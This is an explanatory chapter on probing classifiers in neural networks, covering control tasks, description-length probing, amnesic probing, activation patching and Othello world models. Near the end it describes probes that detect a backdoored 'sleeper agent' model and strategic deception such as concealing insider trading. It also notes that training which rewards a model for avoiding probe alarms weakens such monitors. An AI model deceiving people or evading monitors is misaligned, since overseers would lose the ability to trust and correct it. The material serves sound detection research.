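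## What probing finds in a network's layers

Probing tests whether a layer's activations contain information about a chosen property, such as whether a word is a noun. Attention weights, by contrast, do not show what information a head passes on. A probe can easily score well, but the score is hard to interpret, so much of the research on probing concerns what to compare that score with.

### How to train a probe

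The usual procedure has five steps:

1. The researcher freezes the trained network, so that nothing in the experiment changes its weights.
2. She runs it on many inputs and records the activations at one layer, together with a label for the chosen property.
3. She trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the activations.
4. She measures the probe's accuracy on examples that she held back from its training.
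5. She repeats this for other layers and compares the results.

The most common choice is a linear probe,

ŷ = g(Wh + b)

Here h is the list of activations, W and b are learned in training, and ŷ is the prediction. For a property with several classes, g is the same softmax that attention heads use. A probe with one or more hidden layers between h and the prediction can also detect patterns that no weighted sum captures.

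In the toy lending network, the two units both output 2 for an applicant with income 10 and debt 4. For an applicant with income 7 and debt 3, they output 1 and 2. A probe that adds the two outputs gets 4 and 3, which are the applicants' debts. Neither unit computes debt, but a linear probe can recover it from the two together.

### How the results change with depth

Alain and Bengio trained linear probes at 17 points in ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Each probe had to sort the photographs into the same classes. The probes' error was 99% on the raw image, 94% after the first block of layers, 76% after the seventh, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the last. It rose only once between neighbouring points, by one percentage point. Training forces the classes to be linearly separable at the end, because the network's last step is a linear classifier, but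 it doesn't require the steady improvement in earlier layers.

To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio pooled the activations over the area of the image. This left 256 numbers after the first block and 2,048 after the last, so later probes had more inputs. The extra inputs cannot explain the whole improvement, because the error also fell from 77% to 51% across six blocks that all had 1,024 numbers.

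In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) designed a set of probing tasks for language models. The probe receives only the activations for one or two marked stretches of a sentence and predicts a label, such as the grammatical relation between them. The researchers found that the models represented syntax well, but that their improvement over representations that ignore context was much smaller on tasks about meaning.

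Voita and Titov (2020) repeated these tasks on ELMo in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. ELMo is a language model with a fixed list of numbers for each word and two layers that add context. The table gives the probes' accuracy in per cent. The last column is for a copy of ELMo with the same list of numbers for each word but random weights in the two layers.

| Property | Word lists only | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 1, random weights |
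|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3 | 97.8 | 97.5 | 95.7 |
| Type of phrase | 75.9 | 86.4 | 85.1 | 77.6 |
| Grammatical relation | 80.9 | 94.0 | 92.8 | 90.3 |
| Role in an event (such as who did it) | 81.1 | 91.9 | 90.2 | 84.4 |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 89.9 | 92.9 | 92.2 | 90.7 |
| Relation in meaning between two things | 55.8 | 75.2 | 77.0 | 69.1 |

These figures only partly fit the contrast between syntax and meaning. Context added the most for semantic relations, about 20 points, but only 3 points for phrases that refer to the same thing.

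*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019) applied the same tasks to BERT, a transformer. On average, BERT's layers resolved properties in the order that older language software used, from parts of speech through syntax to meaning. But the paper reports that the order could differ for individual sentences, where information about who did what helped to settle a word's part of speech. A chart of average accuracy by layer therefore does not show the order of events in any one prediction.

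Probes can also look for whole structures. Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, which *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (2020) describes in detail, looks for a sentence's grammatical tree. In such a tree, lines join each word to the word it depends on. In "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama", one line joins "suspense" to "drama", while the path from "unfulfilling" to "drama" has two, by way of "handsome". The probe learns one grid of numbers B for all sentences, so that

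‖B(h_u − h_v)‖² ≈ number of lines between words u and v

The left side is the squared distance between the two words' activations after multiplication by B. Joining the closest words gives the predicted tree, which researchers score by the share of its lines that are correct. *On the Evolution of Syntactic Information Encoded by BERT's Contextualized Representations* (2021) reports that Hewitt and Manning used this probe and found the most syntactic information in layer 7 of BERT's smaller version.

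### What "decodable" means

A property is decodable from a layer if a probe of a stated type, trained on labelled activations from that layer, predicts the property on held-out examples better than a stated baseline. The baseline may be as simple as always guessing the most common label. If 90% of the examples have that label, a probe with 90% accuracy does no better than this baseline.

A probe can score far above the baseline even if the network has not computed the property, because the property may already be obvious from the input. ELMo's word lists alone give a word's part of speech 91.3% of the time, because most words nearly always belong to the same class. In the toy lending network, debt is itself an input, so a probe can easily recover it. Comparing the probe's score with that of the same probe run on the input shows how much the layers have added.

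The probe may also have computed the property itself. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, give an extreme case. Developers build some captioning systems by training a language model to write captions from the activations of a frozen image network. Formally, that language model is a probe, but its fluent captions don't show that the image network contains English grammar, because the language model supplies the grammar.

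Finally, the probe may have found a cue that usually accompanies the property. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a layer represents contrast, and nearly all the contrasts in her dataset of film reviews contain "but". A probe that detects only this word will score well, but it will wrongly find a contrast in "nothing but praise" and miss the one in "handsome, yet unfulfilling".

### Random labels and untrained networks

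*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how much a probe can learn by itself by giving it a task unrelated to language. Each word in the vocabulary is assigned one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random. If "drama" draws the tag for verbs, it counts as a verb wherever it appears. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. The table gives results for ELMo's first layer.

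| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The two probes with a hidden layer score almost no higher on the real tags but are much better at memorising. The probe with 1,000 hidden units scores 97.3%, but this is weak evidence about ELMo because the same probe scores 92.8% on nonsense tags. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not solve the problem, but using a smaller hidden layer or fewer training examples did.

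Selectivity can change a comparison between layers. A linear probe for parts of speech was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Earlier researchers had concluded that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes use word identity as a shortcut, because individual words are easier to recognise from the first layer, which is closer to the input words.

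High selectivity does not rule out every shortcut. Random tags test whether a probe memorises words, so they don't detect a probe that relies on the ending "-s" to find plurals. *Probing Classifiers* also notes that it is less clear how to build such a test for properties of whole sentences.

Another control keeps the real labels and replaces the trained network with an untrained one. Random weights contain nothing learned from data, but they still mix information from neighbouring words, which a probe can use. In the ELMo table, the random layer reaches 95.7% for parts of speech, so training the layer adds only 2.1 points, compared with 8.8 for types of phrase. Alain and Bengio found the same with handwritten digits, where a linear probe's error fell from 8% on the image to 2% in the layers of an untrained network.

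### Counting the effort

A probe's accuracy doesn't show how difficult it was to extract the labels from the activations. Voita and Titov measure this difficulty as the fewest bits needed to send the labels to someone who has only the activations. The better the activations predict the labels, the fewer bits are needed.

In one version, called online coding, Alice sends the labels in blocks. Bob knows nothing about the labels at first, so with K possible labels, each one in the first block takes log₂ K bits. Both then train the same probe on that block and use it for the next one. If the probe gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. They retrain after every block, and the total number of bits sent is the description length.

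Suppose 1,000 labels of four kinds are sent in blocks of 100, 400 and 500. The first block takes 200 bits. If the pattern is simple, the probe may give the correct label a probability of 0.9 from then on, which takes about 0.15 bits per label and brings the total to about 337 bits. If the labels are random tags, the probe might give the correct label a probability of only 0.3 in the second block and reach 0.9 in the third, for a total of about 971 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the second needed far more examples.

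On ELMo's word lists, a probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the description length was 302,000 bits for the random tags and 173,000 for the real ones. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on these lists. Accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight of them, and description length ranked them correctly in all ten.

A second version, variational coding, also counts the bits needed to send the probe, and in doing so removes unneeded units. For ELMo's first layer, a probe starting with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each kept 55 units in one and 35 in the other for the real tags, but 272 and 260 for the random ones.

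Description length also separates trained from untrained networks more clearly. To identify types of phrase, online coding needed 570,000 bits with ELMo's first layer, 1,081,000 with random weights and 1,149,000 with the word lists alone, so the random layer helped very little. But variational and online coding do not always agree. For identifying phrases that refer to the same thing, ELMo's trained second layer did slightly worse than a random one under variational coding and clearly better under online coding.

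### Whether a probe should be simple

Hewitt and Liang's results seem to favour simple probes. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the opposite. If the aim of probing is to measure how much information the activations R contain about a property T, the quantity to estimate is

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the average number of bits needed to state the property, and H(T | R) is the number still needed by someone who knows the activations. A probe's average loss in bits can be higher than H(T | R) but never lower, so the probe with the lowest loss gives the closest estimate.

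One argument challenges the use of probing to study networks. No layer can add information, so the activations cannot contain more about the property than the sentence does. If no two sentences produce exactly the same activations, they cannot contain less either, because one could in principle recover the sentence from them. A perfect probe would then find the same amount of information in every layer, even in an untrained network, so its score would describe the language rather than the network.

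The assumption that each input produces unique activations fails in the toy lending network. An applicant with income 4 and debt 1 produces the outputs 2 and 0, and so does an applicant with income 6 and debt 2, so no probe could recover both debts from these outputs. The assumption is much more plausible for a language model, which has hundreds or thousands of activations for each word.

Pimentel and colleagues then compared a multilingual version of BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed list of numbers whatever the sentence. For English parts of speech, H(T) was 3.61 bits, of which the best probes left 0.23 unexplained with BERT and 0.39 with fastText. BERT did better in only five of the eleven languages. For grammatical relations it did better in all eleven, but by at most 12% of H(T). In theory, BERT's activations can never contain less information than a fixed list, since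 one can recover the word from them. BERT's failure to do better in six languages therefore shows how far even strong probes, trained on limited data, are from perfect.

The reply is that probing is meant to show how easily a property can be extracted from a layer, not how much information the layer contains. Alain and Bengio had already used the raw code of a lion photograph to show that information can be present but useless. A layer can make a property easier to extract. Pimentel and colleagues accept this as a legitimate aim, but object that nobody had properly defined ease of extraction and that counting a probe's layers is a poor substitute for a definition. Description length is one serious attempt at a definition, because it accounts for the number of examples or the complexity of the probe that extraction requires.

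Another reason to take linear probes seriously does not depend on information theory. A unit in the next layer begins by computing a weighted sum of its inputs, so it could pick up a linearly decodable property directly. Davies and Khakzar give the opposing argument that only the last layer has to make its classes linearly separable. Earlier layers have many non-linear steps after them, so the network may store a property in a form that only those steps can decode.

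The right probe therefore depends on the purpose. A hospital that wants to know whether someone could recover patients' identities from stored activations should try the strongest probe it can build, because an attacker would do the same. A researcher who wants to know which information is easy to use in a layer's output learns more from a simple probe or from description lengths.

### Why a failed probe does not prove absence

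Suppose a layer has two activations, each either 0 or 1, and a property holds when exactly one of them is 1. The activations determine the property, but a linear probe can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, while a probe with a small hidden layer can classify all four.

Hewitt and Liang found a similar effect in real networks when they trained probes to find the word that each word in a sentence depends on. Even after they adjusted the probes to limit memorising, the best one with hidden layers was right 92.8% of the time and the simpler one 91.0%. They concluded that the simpler type cannot extract some information about syntax.

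*DIRECTPROBE* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) tests, without training a probe, whether a linear classifier can separate a network's activations by label. It merges the activations of words with the same label into groups, as long as groups with different labels do not overlap. If a linear classifier can separate the labels, one group per label should be enough. For 17 parts of speech, BERT's activations formed 17 groups, but those of a larger model, RoBERTa-large, formed 1,487. These counts exaggerate the practical difference, since a linear classifier trained on RoBERTa-large's activations still labelled 99.97% of its training examples correctly.

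A probe can also fail because it had too few training examples or a poor random initialisation. Zhou and Srikumar found that the same classifier's accuracy in identifying the meanings of prepositions varied by up to 8% between training runs. Barez and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report results for several runs and data splits, and they say that low accuracy cannot support the conclusion that "the property is not encoded". A negative result is more convincing if the same probe, with the same amount of data, succeeds at another layer.

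### Whether probes carry over to new data

Held-out examples normally come from the same dataset as the training examples, so a probe can pass the usual test and still fail on other data. The debt probe for the toy lending network is exact for every applicant whose income is between two and three times her debt. If the bank trained and tested it only on such applicants, it would look perfect. But for the applicant with income 4 and debt 3, whose unit outputs are 0 and 5, it gives a debt of 5 instead of 3.

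Some probes work well on inputs unlike their training data. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a "sleeper agent", a language model deliberately trained to behave normally until a trigger, such as the year 2024, appeared in the prompt. MacDiarmid and colleagues built the probe from pairs of short exchanges in which a person asks the assistant whether it is doing something dangerous and it answers yes or no. They subtracted the average activations for "no" from those for "yes", then scored new inputs by how far their activations pointed in the resulting direction. Although the probe's training data contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, the probe scored an input with the trigger higher than one without it more than 99% of the time.

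That figure may reflect the model more than the probe. MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute it to a difference between the two kinds of input so large that many other directions would also have separated them. The experiment does not show that the probe had found a general sign of danger, or that it would detect a harmful tendency nobody had planted.

*Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) reports that one structural probe could reconstruct syntax-tree distances in all the languages tested with multilingual BERT, which suggests that the model represents syntax similarly across them.

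Researchers still use structural probes on current language models, and their conclusions can depend on whether a probe stays accurate on sentences unlike those it was trained on. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) trains its probes on articles from the *Wall Street Journal*. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) trains a probe for each layer on ordinary English web text and uses it to compare distances in specially written sentences with different constructions. If the probe is less accurate on one of those constructions, the difference in distance may come from the probe rather than the language model.

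A probe can also stop working when the network changes, even if the data stay the same. Barez and colleagues report that a probe trained at one stage of a network's training gets worse when used at another, because the network may have rearranged its activations. A company that monitors a model with a probe therefore has to retest the probe after every update and may have to retrain it.

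## Whether the network uses what a probe finds

A network can contain information that it does not use to make predictions. For example, a network that scores film reviews might have a layer with two activations, h = (s, g), where s measures how favourable the wording is and g is 1 if the review contains a contrast and 0 otherwise. The rest of the network outputs s. A probe can detect contrasts perfectly by returning g, but for a review with h = (3, 1), changing g leaves the output at 3.

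A probe's ability to predict a property from a network's activations does not show that the network uses that property. *Probing Classifiers* attributes this to the experiment's design, in which researchers train the network and the probe on different tasks and the network's output does not affect the probe's score. To show that the network uses the property, researchers must intervene to change it in the activations, keep everything else in them the same, and check whether the output changes.

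### Properties that the task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether training leaves a network with only the information its task requires. They used networks that decide whether one sentence follows from another. From a large dataset they picked the 69,652 sentence pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense can't help with these pairs because it never varies. They trained some networks on this set and others on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses, then trained probes to distinguish past from present in new sentences. They repeated the experiment for whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, and again for its object.

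The table gives probe accuracy in per cent for a recurrent network that averages its activations over the words of a sentence. Guessing would give 50%. In the middle columns, the network started with a list of numbers for each word, which another program had learned from a large body of text. In the last two columns, these lists were random.

| Property | Learned lists, property varied | Learned lists, property constant | Random lists, property varied | Random lists, property constant |
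|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Probes detected the property almost equally well whether or not it could help with the task. Much of the information came from the pretrained word embeddings, but even networks that started with random embeddings learned some of it.

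Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which a network classified pairs of strings by whether both began with the same letter, "a" or "b". They inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe's accuracy at detecting the "c" was well above chance, although the letter was irrelevant to the task. Probes did worse on networks with fewer activations, so spare capacity may be one reason why networks keep irrelevant information.

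These experiments show that tense was not useful for the training task, but they don't establish that the networks ignored it, because nobody changed the tense and compared the outputs. A network trained only on past-tense pairs might still give different answers for present-tense ones.

### Removing the property

A linear probe's weights w define a direction among the activations. Moving the activations along this direction changes the probe's score, and moving them at right angles to it does not. To remove the direction, a program calculates

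h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

Here h·w is the sum of each activation times its weight, and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. In the film example, w is (0, 1), so the activations change from (3, 1) to (3, 0). The output stays at 3, which confirms that the network does not use g.

In a real network, a new probe can often find the same property in another direction. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, therefore repeat the removal:

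1. They train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. They remove the directions it uses, one for each possible label.
3. They train a new probe on what remains, and continue until no linear probe does more than one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label.
4. They feed the remaining activations into the rest of the network and measure how much its performance changes.

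"Amnesic Probing" removed the directions that probes used to predict a property from the last layer of BERT, which has 768 activations per word, and measured how often the model still predicted the correct word. The words were visible in the input, and BERT was right about 94% of the time before any removal. Removing many directions can harm a network whatever information they carry, so the paper also tested the effect of removing equally many random directions.

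| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
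| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that a probe can decode but BERT does not use, at least at this point in the network. Probes found the start of a phrase 85.1% of the time, against 59.3% for guessing, yet BERT predicted words slightly better without that information. The best evidence of use is for the 12 broad parts of speech, since removing them lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by about 4.

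The changed predictions also suggest that BERT uses part-of-speech information mainly to identify positions that need a grammatical word rather than a noun or verb. In some sentences the prediction changed from "and" to "rotate", or from "of" to "say". In a version of the test that hid each word from BERT, accuracy on conjunctions fell from 78.0% to 4.3%, but accuracy on nouns fell only from 42.9% to 34.3%.

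Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT also uses grammatical relations, but their evidence for this is weak. They removed 738 of the 768 directions, and removing random directions lowered accuracy nearly as much. With the words hidden, accuracy was 4.7% after either removal.

Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing a property mattered. Six properties are too few to settle the question, and *Probing Classifiers* cites contrary evidence from Lovering and colleagues. They found that a model's predictions were more likely to be consistent with a property when it was easier to extract, as measured by description length.

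A probe also does not show where in the network a property matters. When the words were visible, probes could identify broad parts of speech with over 80% accuracy in every layer of BERT. Removing this information had the largest effect at layer 11, where accuracy fell by 41 points.

### Swapping activations between two inputs

Removal leaves the network with activations that may never occur naturally. Activation patching avoids much of this problem by taking the replacement from another input. *PatchLens* (2026) explains the method as three runs of the model on two prompts:

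1. The researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and saves the activations.
2. She runs it on "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome".
3. She repeats the second run but replaces the activations at one layer and position with those saved from the first.

If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the replaced activations carried information that affects the answer. A researcher can repeat this for every layer and position to see where such information is.

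The choice of prompts determines what the experiment tests. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out that the activations for "The Colosseum is in" represent that the text is in English and concerns a location, as well as the landmark itself. Swapping in activations from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, while swapping in those from "Il Colosseo è dentro" changes only the language.

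To test what a probe has found, a researcher can swap only the part of the activations that lies along the probe's direction. With v as that direction, scaled to length 1, the activations for input B become

h_B + (h_A·v − h_B·v) v

In the film example, let A be (3, 1) and B be (−2, 0). Swapping along the contrast direction (0, 1) changes B to (−2, 1), and the output stays at −2. Swapping along (1, 0) changes B to (3, 0), and the output rises to 3.

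### A network that uses the board

The best-known example of a network using what a probe found involves the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the state of the board.

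In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only the list of squares played, such as "A4", without the board or the rules. On new games, the next move it rated most likely was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network.

They then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time in every layer. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong 1.7% of the time in the seventh layer, compared with 26.2% in an untrained network.

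To find out whether the network used this information, they chose a square and adjusted the activations until the probe predicted a different disc there. They then let the network continue from the altered activations and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If that board had ten legal moves, for example, they took the network's ten most likely moves and counted how many were illegal and how many legal moves were missing.

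Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler way to read and edit the same network. They labelled each disc "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player to move. A linear probe for these labels was up to 99.6% accurate, against 75.0% for black and white. Black is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so finding a disc's colour requires combining whose disc it is with whose turn it is, which a weighted sum can't do. The earlier linear probes had failed because they were trained on colour labels, although the network held the information in a form that a linear probe could read. To edit the board, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations in each layer.

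| Experiment | Change to the board | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | One disc changes colour | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues | The same, on boards that no legal game can reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues | One disc changes colour | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues | One disc disappears | 2.73 | 0.02 |

This is much stronger evidence than a drop in performance. Almost any damage can make a network worse, but random damage would hardly ever produce the legal moves of one particular altered board. The network also can't have memorised the answers for unreachable boards, because those boards never occurred in its training.

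Even here, the board does not explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game, the correct moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board. Few squares are empty by then and most of them are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Editing the board still worked at this stage, giving 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit, so the network may combine several methods.

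*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the work to seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy. Yuan and Søgaard describe this as considerably stronger evidence that such models learn the board. The result shows that the finding is not limited to one network, but high accuracy alone does not show that the other models use the board to choose a move.

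### How interventions mislead

An intervention may change more than the property it targets. Suppose contrasts are more common in favourable reviews, and the probe for contrast has learned to weight s and g equally, so that w is (1, 1). Removing this direction changes (3, 1) to (1, −1). The network never uses g, but its output falls from 3 to 1 because the probe's direction includes some of s, so removing that direction also reduces s.

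Elazar and colleagues checked for such damage by giving BERT the correct label for the removed property and retraining its last step. With the 12 parts of speech, accuracy recovered to 97.3%, so the label could make up for whatever the removal had destroyed. With grammatical relations, it recovered only to 73.8%, so the removal had evidently destroyed other information too.

The opposite mistake is to conclude from an unchanged output that the network does not use the property, when it may hold a second copy of it. Suppose the film network has three activations, s, g and g′, where g and g′ are both 1 if a review contains a contrast, and the output is s plus the larger of g and g′. For a review with a contrast, setting either g or g′ to 0 leaves the output unchanged because the other is still 1. Setting both to 0 lowers the output by one point, which shows that the network does use the contrast.

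Adding the property can show an effect that removing it does not. In a review without a contrast, g and g′ are both 0, and setting either to 1 raises the output by 1. If the output depended on the smaller of the two instead, removing the property from either copy would lower the output, but adding it to only one copy would have no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda use similar examples to argue that patching information out tests whether the activations are necessary for the behaviour, while patching it in tests whether they are sufficient.

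Real networks do contain spare copies. The Othello network changed its predictions only when researchers edited enough of its layers, probably because later layers still received information from the unedited ones. After Elazar and colleagues removed the broad parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. Some attention heads start doing a task only when researchers disable the head that normally does it. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which such backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect. A researcher would then still see an effect, but at less than a third of its true size.

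This kind of removal also erases only what linear probes can find. The network may still encode the property in a non-linear form and use it, which is another reason to treat an unchanged output with caution.

A changed output can mislead as well, because the intervention may activate a part of the network that is normally idle. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this happens when researchers swap activations along a single direction. Suppose a layer has two activations, (g, d), and the output equals d. In every normal input d is 0, and g is 1 for input A and −1 for input B. The network does not use g at all. Swapping along a direction halfway between the two activations gives

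(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The swap turns a difference in g, which has no effect, into a value of d that never occurs naturally. This value raises the output from 0 to 1, even though the network does not use the difference between A and B.

Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a language model whose task was to name the recipient in sentences like "John gave a bottle of milk to". They used an optimisation program to search for a swap that would change the answer. The direction it found appeared to encode the order of the names, but it lay in a layer that contributed almost nothing to the task. A probe's direction is probably less exposed to this error, because a probe is trained to predict a property, not to change the output. Researchers can still check for the error by testing whether the whole layer affects the task.

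### What a probe's score says about one input

For a single input, a probe's score shows how closely the activations resemble those of labelled examples. A score of 0.9 for "contains a contrast" does not measure how much the contrast contributed to the prediction. Explaining the prediction would require showing that the score is right for this input and that removing the contrast from these activations changes the output.

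Evidence that a network uses a property on average does not show that the property mattered to a particular prediction. BERT uses parts of speech, but removing information about them hardly affected its accuracy on most nouns, so they may have had little effect on its prediction of a particular noun.

Probing can produce a local explanation when combined with an intervention on each input. Li and colleagues explained a predicted Othello move by editing one square of the board at a time and recording how much the move's probability fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares whose edits lowered the probability most were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In a network trained on championship games, many other squares also mattered, as one would expect if it had learned some strategy.

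These maps have an advantage over attributions to the input because they explain a prediction in terms of the board rather than the list of moves the network was given. They also share the weakness of any method that changes one thing at a time. If a move is legal because it traps discs along two lines, editing a disc in one line leaves the move legal, so the map may give both lines low values.

### Probes as detectors

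Detection is a different aim from explanation, and a probe can detect something using information that the network ignores. If g were 1 for every harmful request and 0 for every harmless one, a monitor could rely on g even if g had no effect on the network's output.

The "sleeper agent" probe described earlier would help a company stop the model before it misbehaves. It does not show how the trigger produces the behaviour, or whether the direction the probe uses contributes to it.

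Later work has tested probes on deception that nobody had deliberately planted. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple examples of honest and dishonest answers from Llama 3.3 70B, then tested the probes in more realistic situations, such as one in which the model concealed insider trading. The AUROC, the chance that a deceptive answer scores higher than an honest one, was between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that raised a false alarm on 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers. The researchers still considered this insufficient for a robust defence.

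A false alarm rate of 1% is a serious problem when deception is rare. If 100 of 100,000 conversations are deceptive, a probe that catches 95% of them raises 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones. Fewer than one alarm in ten is correct, so the company needs a second check before it acts.

Companies have nevertheless begun to use probes, partly because they need very little computation beyond what the model already does. In *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini*, Kramár and colleagues (2026) studied probes that detect attempts to misuse Google's language model for cyberattacks. Existing designs failed on inputs much longer than those in their training data. The researchers developed designs that handled long inputs better, and combined probes with a language model prompted to check the same text. Their results informed the probes that Google deployed in the public version of Gemini.

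Training can also make probes less reliable, especially if it rewards the model for avoiding their alarms.

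## One prediction explained by all three methods

A two-word film review is short enough to explain in full with SHAP, attention weights and a probe. In this invented example, a sentiment network scores "not bad" at +1, where a positive score means a favourable review. It scores "bad" alone at −2, "not" alone at −0.2 and an empty text at 0.

### Three answers about "not bad"

With the empty text as the baseline, "not" changes the score by −0.2 if it becomes known first and by 3 if it becomes known second. "Bad" changes it by −2 if first and by 1.2 if second. The SHAP values are the averages:

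"not": ½ × (−0.2) + ½ × 3 = 1.4

"bad": ½ × (−2) + ½ × 1.2 = −0.4

The SHAP values add up to the score of 1. Deleting "bad" from this review would lower the score from 1 to −0.2, even though the word has a sensible-looking negative value.

The two values also hide how much the words depend on each other. If each word had a separate effect, "not bad" would score −0.2 − 2 = −2.2. The actual score is 3.2 points higher. This difference is the interaction, and SHAP adds half of it to each word's separate effect. A network with no interaction at all could have the same SHAP values:

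| Text | Network in the example | Network without interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0 |
| "not" | −0.2 | 1.4 |
| "bad" | −2 | −0.4 |
| "not bad" | 1 | 1 |
| SHAP values | 1.4 and −0.4 | 1.4 and −0.4 |

Most people would explain the score by saying that "not" reversed "bad". This reversal is visible in the four scores but not in the two SHAP values.

Now suppose that the network's last layer has one attention head, with a weight of 0.2 on "not" and 0.8 on "bad". A heat map would shade "bad" four times as strongly, which is a strange reason for a favourable score. However, earlier layers may have moved information from "not" into the position of "bad". If that position would add 1.3 to the score at full weight, and the position of "not" would subtract 0.2, the score is

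0.8 × 1.3 + 0.2 × (−0.2) = 1

The position of "bad" then raises the score, although the word "bad" has a negative SHAP value. Both can be true because the weight of 0.8 is for a position in the last layer, while the SHAP value of −0.4 is for a word in the input.

Finally, a probe trained to detect negation gives a probability of 0.97 that this text contains it. A researcher then removes the probe's direction from the activations and runs the remaining layers to test whether the network uses the negation. The score falls from 1 to −1.5, so the network relied on that direction for this text. If the network had not used the direction, the score would have stayed at 1, even though the probe would still have given 0.97. She should also remove random directions, as in amnesic probing, to rule out general damage to the activations as the cause of the drop.

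SHAP cannot reveal this difference. It depends only on the scores for the four texts, so two networks with the same four scores have the same SHAP values, even if only one of them uses the direction the probe found.

### When attribution methods disagree

Even methods that all assign numbers to the inputs can disagree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who worked with such methods. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. The data scientists compared the top features, their order and their signs, but 24 thought the sizes of the numbers were not comparable between methods.

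The researchers turned these answers into six measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only the shared features that are in the same position, sign agreement counts only those with the same sign, and signed rank agreement counts only those that match in both position and sign. The other two measures compare how the explanations order a set of features the user selects.

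The loan equation shows that two explanations can disagree and both be correct. For the applicant with an income of 40 and three missed payments, the gradient is 0.05 for income and −0.8 for missed payments, and the SHAP values are −0.5 and −1.6. Feature and rank agreement are both 1, but sign agreement is only 0.5. The gradient for income is positive because more income would raise her score, while the SHAP value is negative because her income is below average.

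Krishna and colleagues then compared Kernel SHAP, LIME and four gradient-based methods. For a recurrent network that sorts news by topic, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. For photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP, which were compared by image region, but 0.001 between two gradient-based methods, which were compared pixel by pixel.

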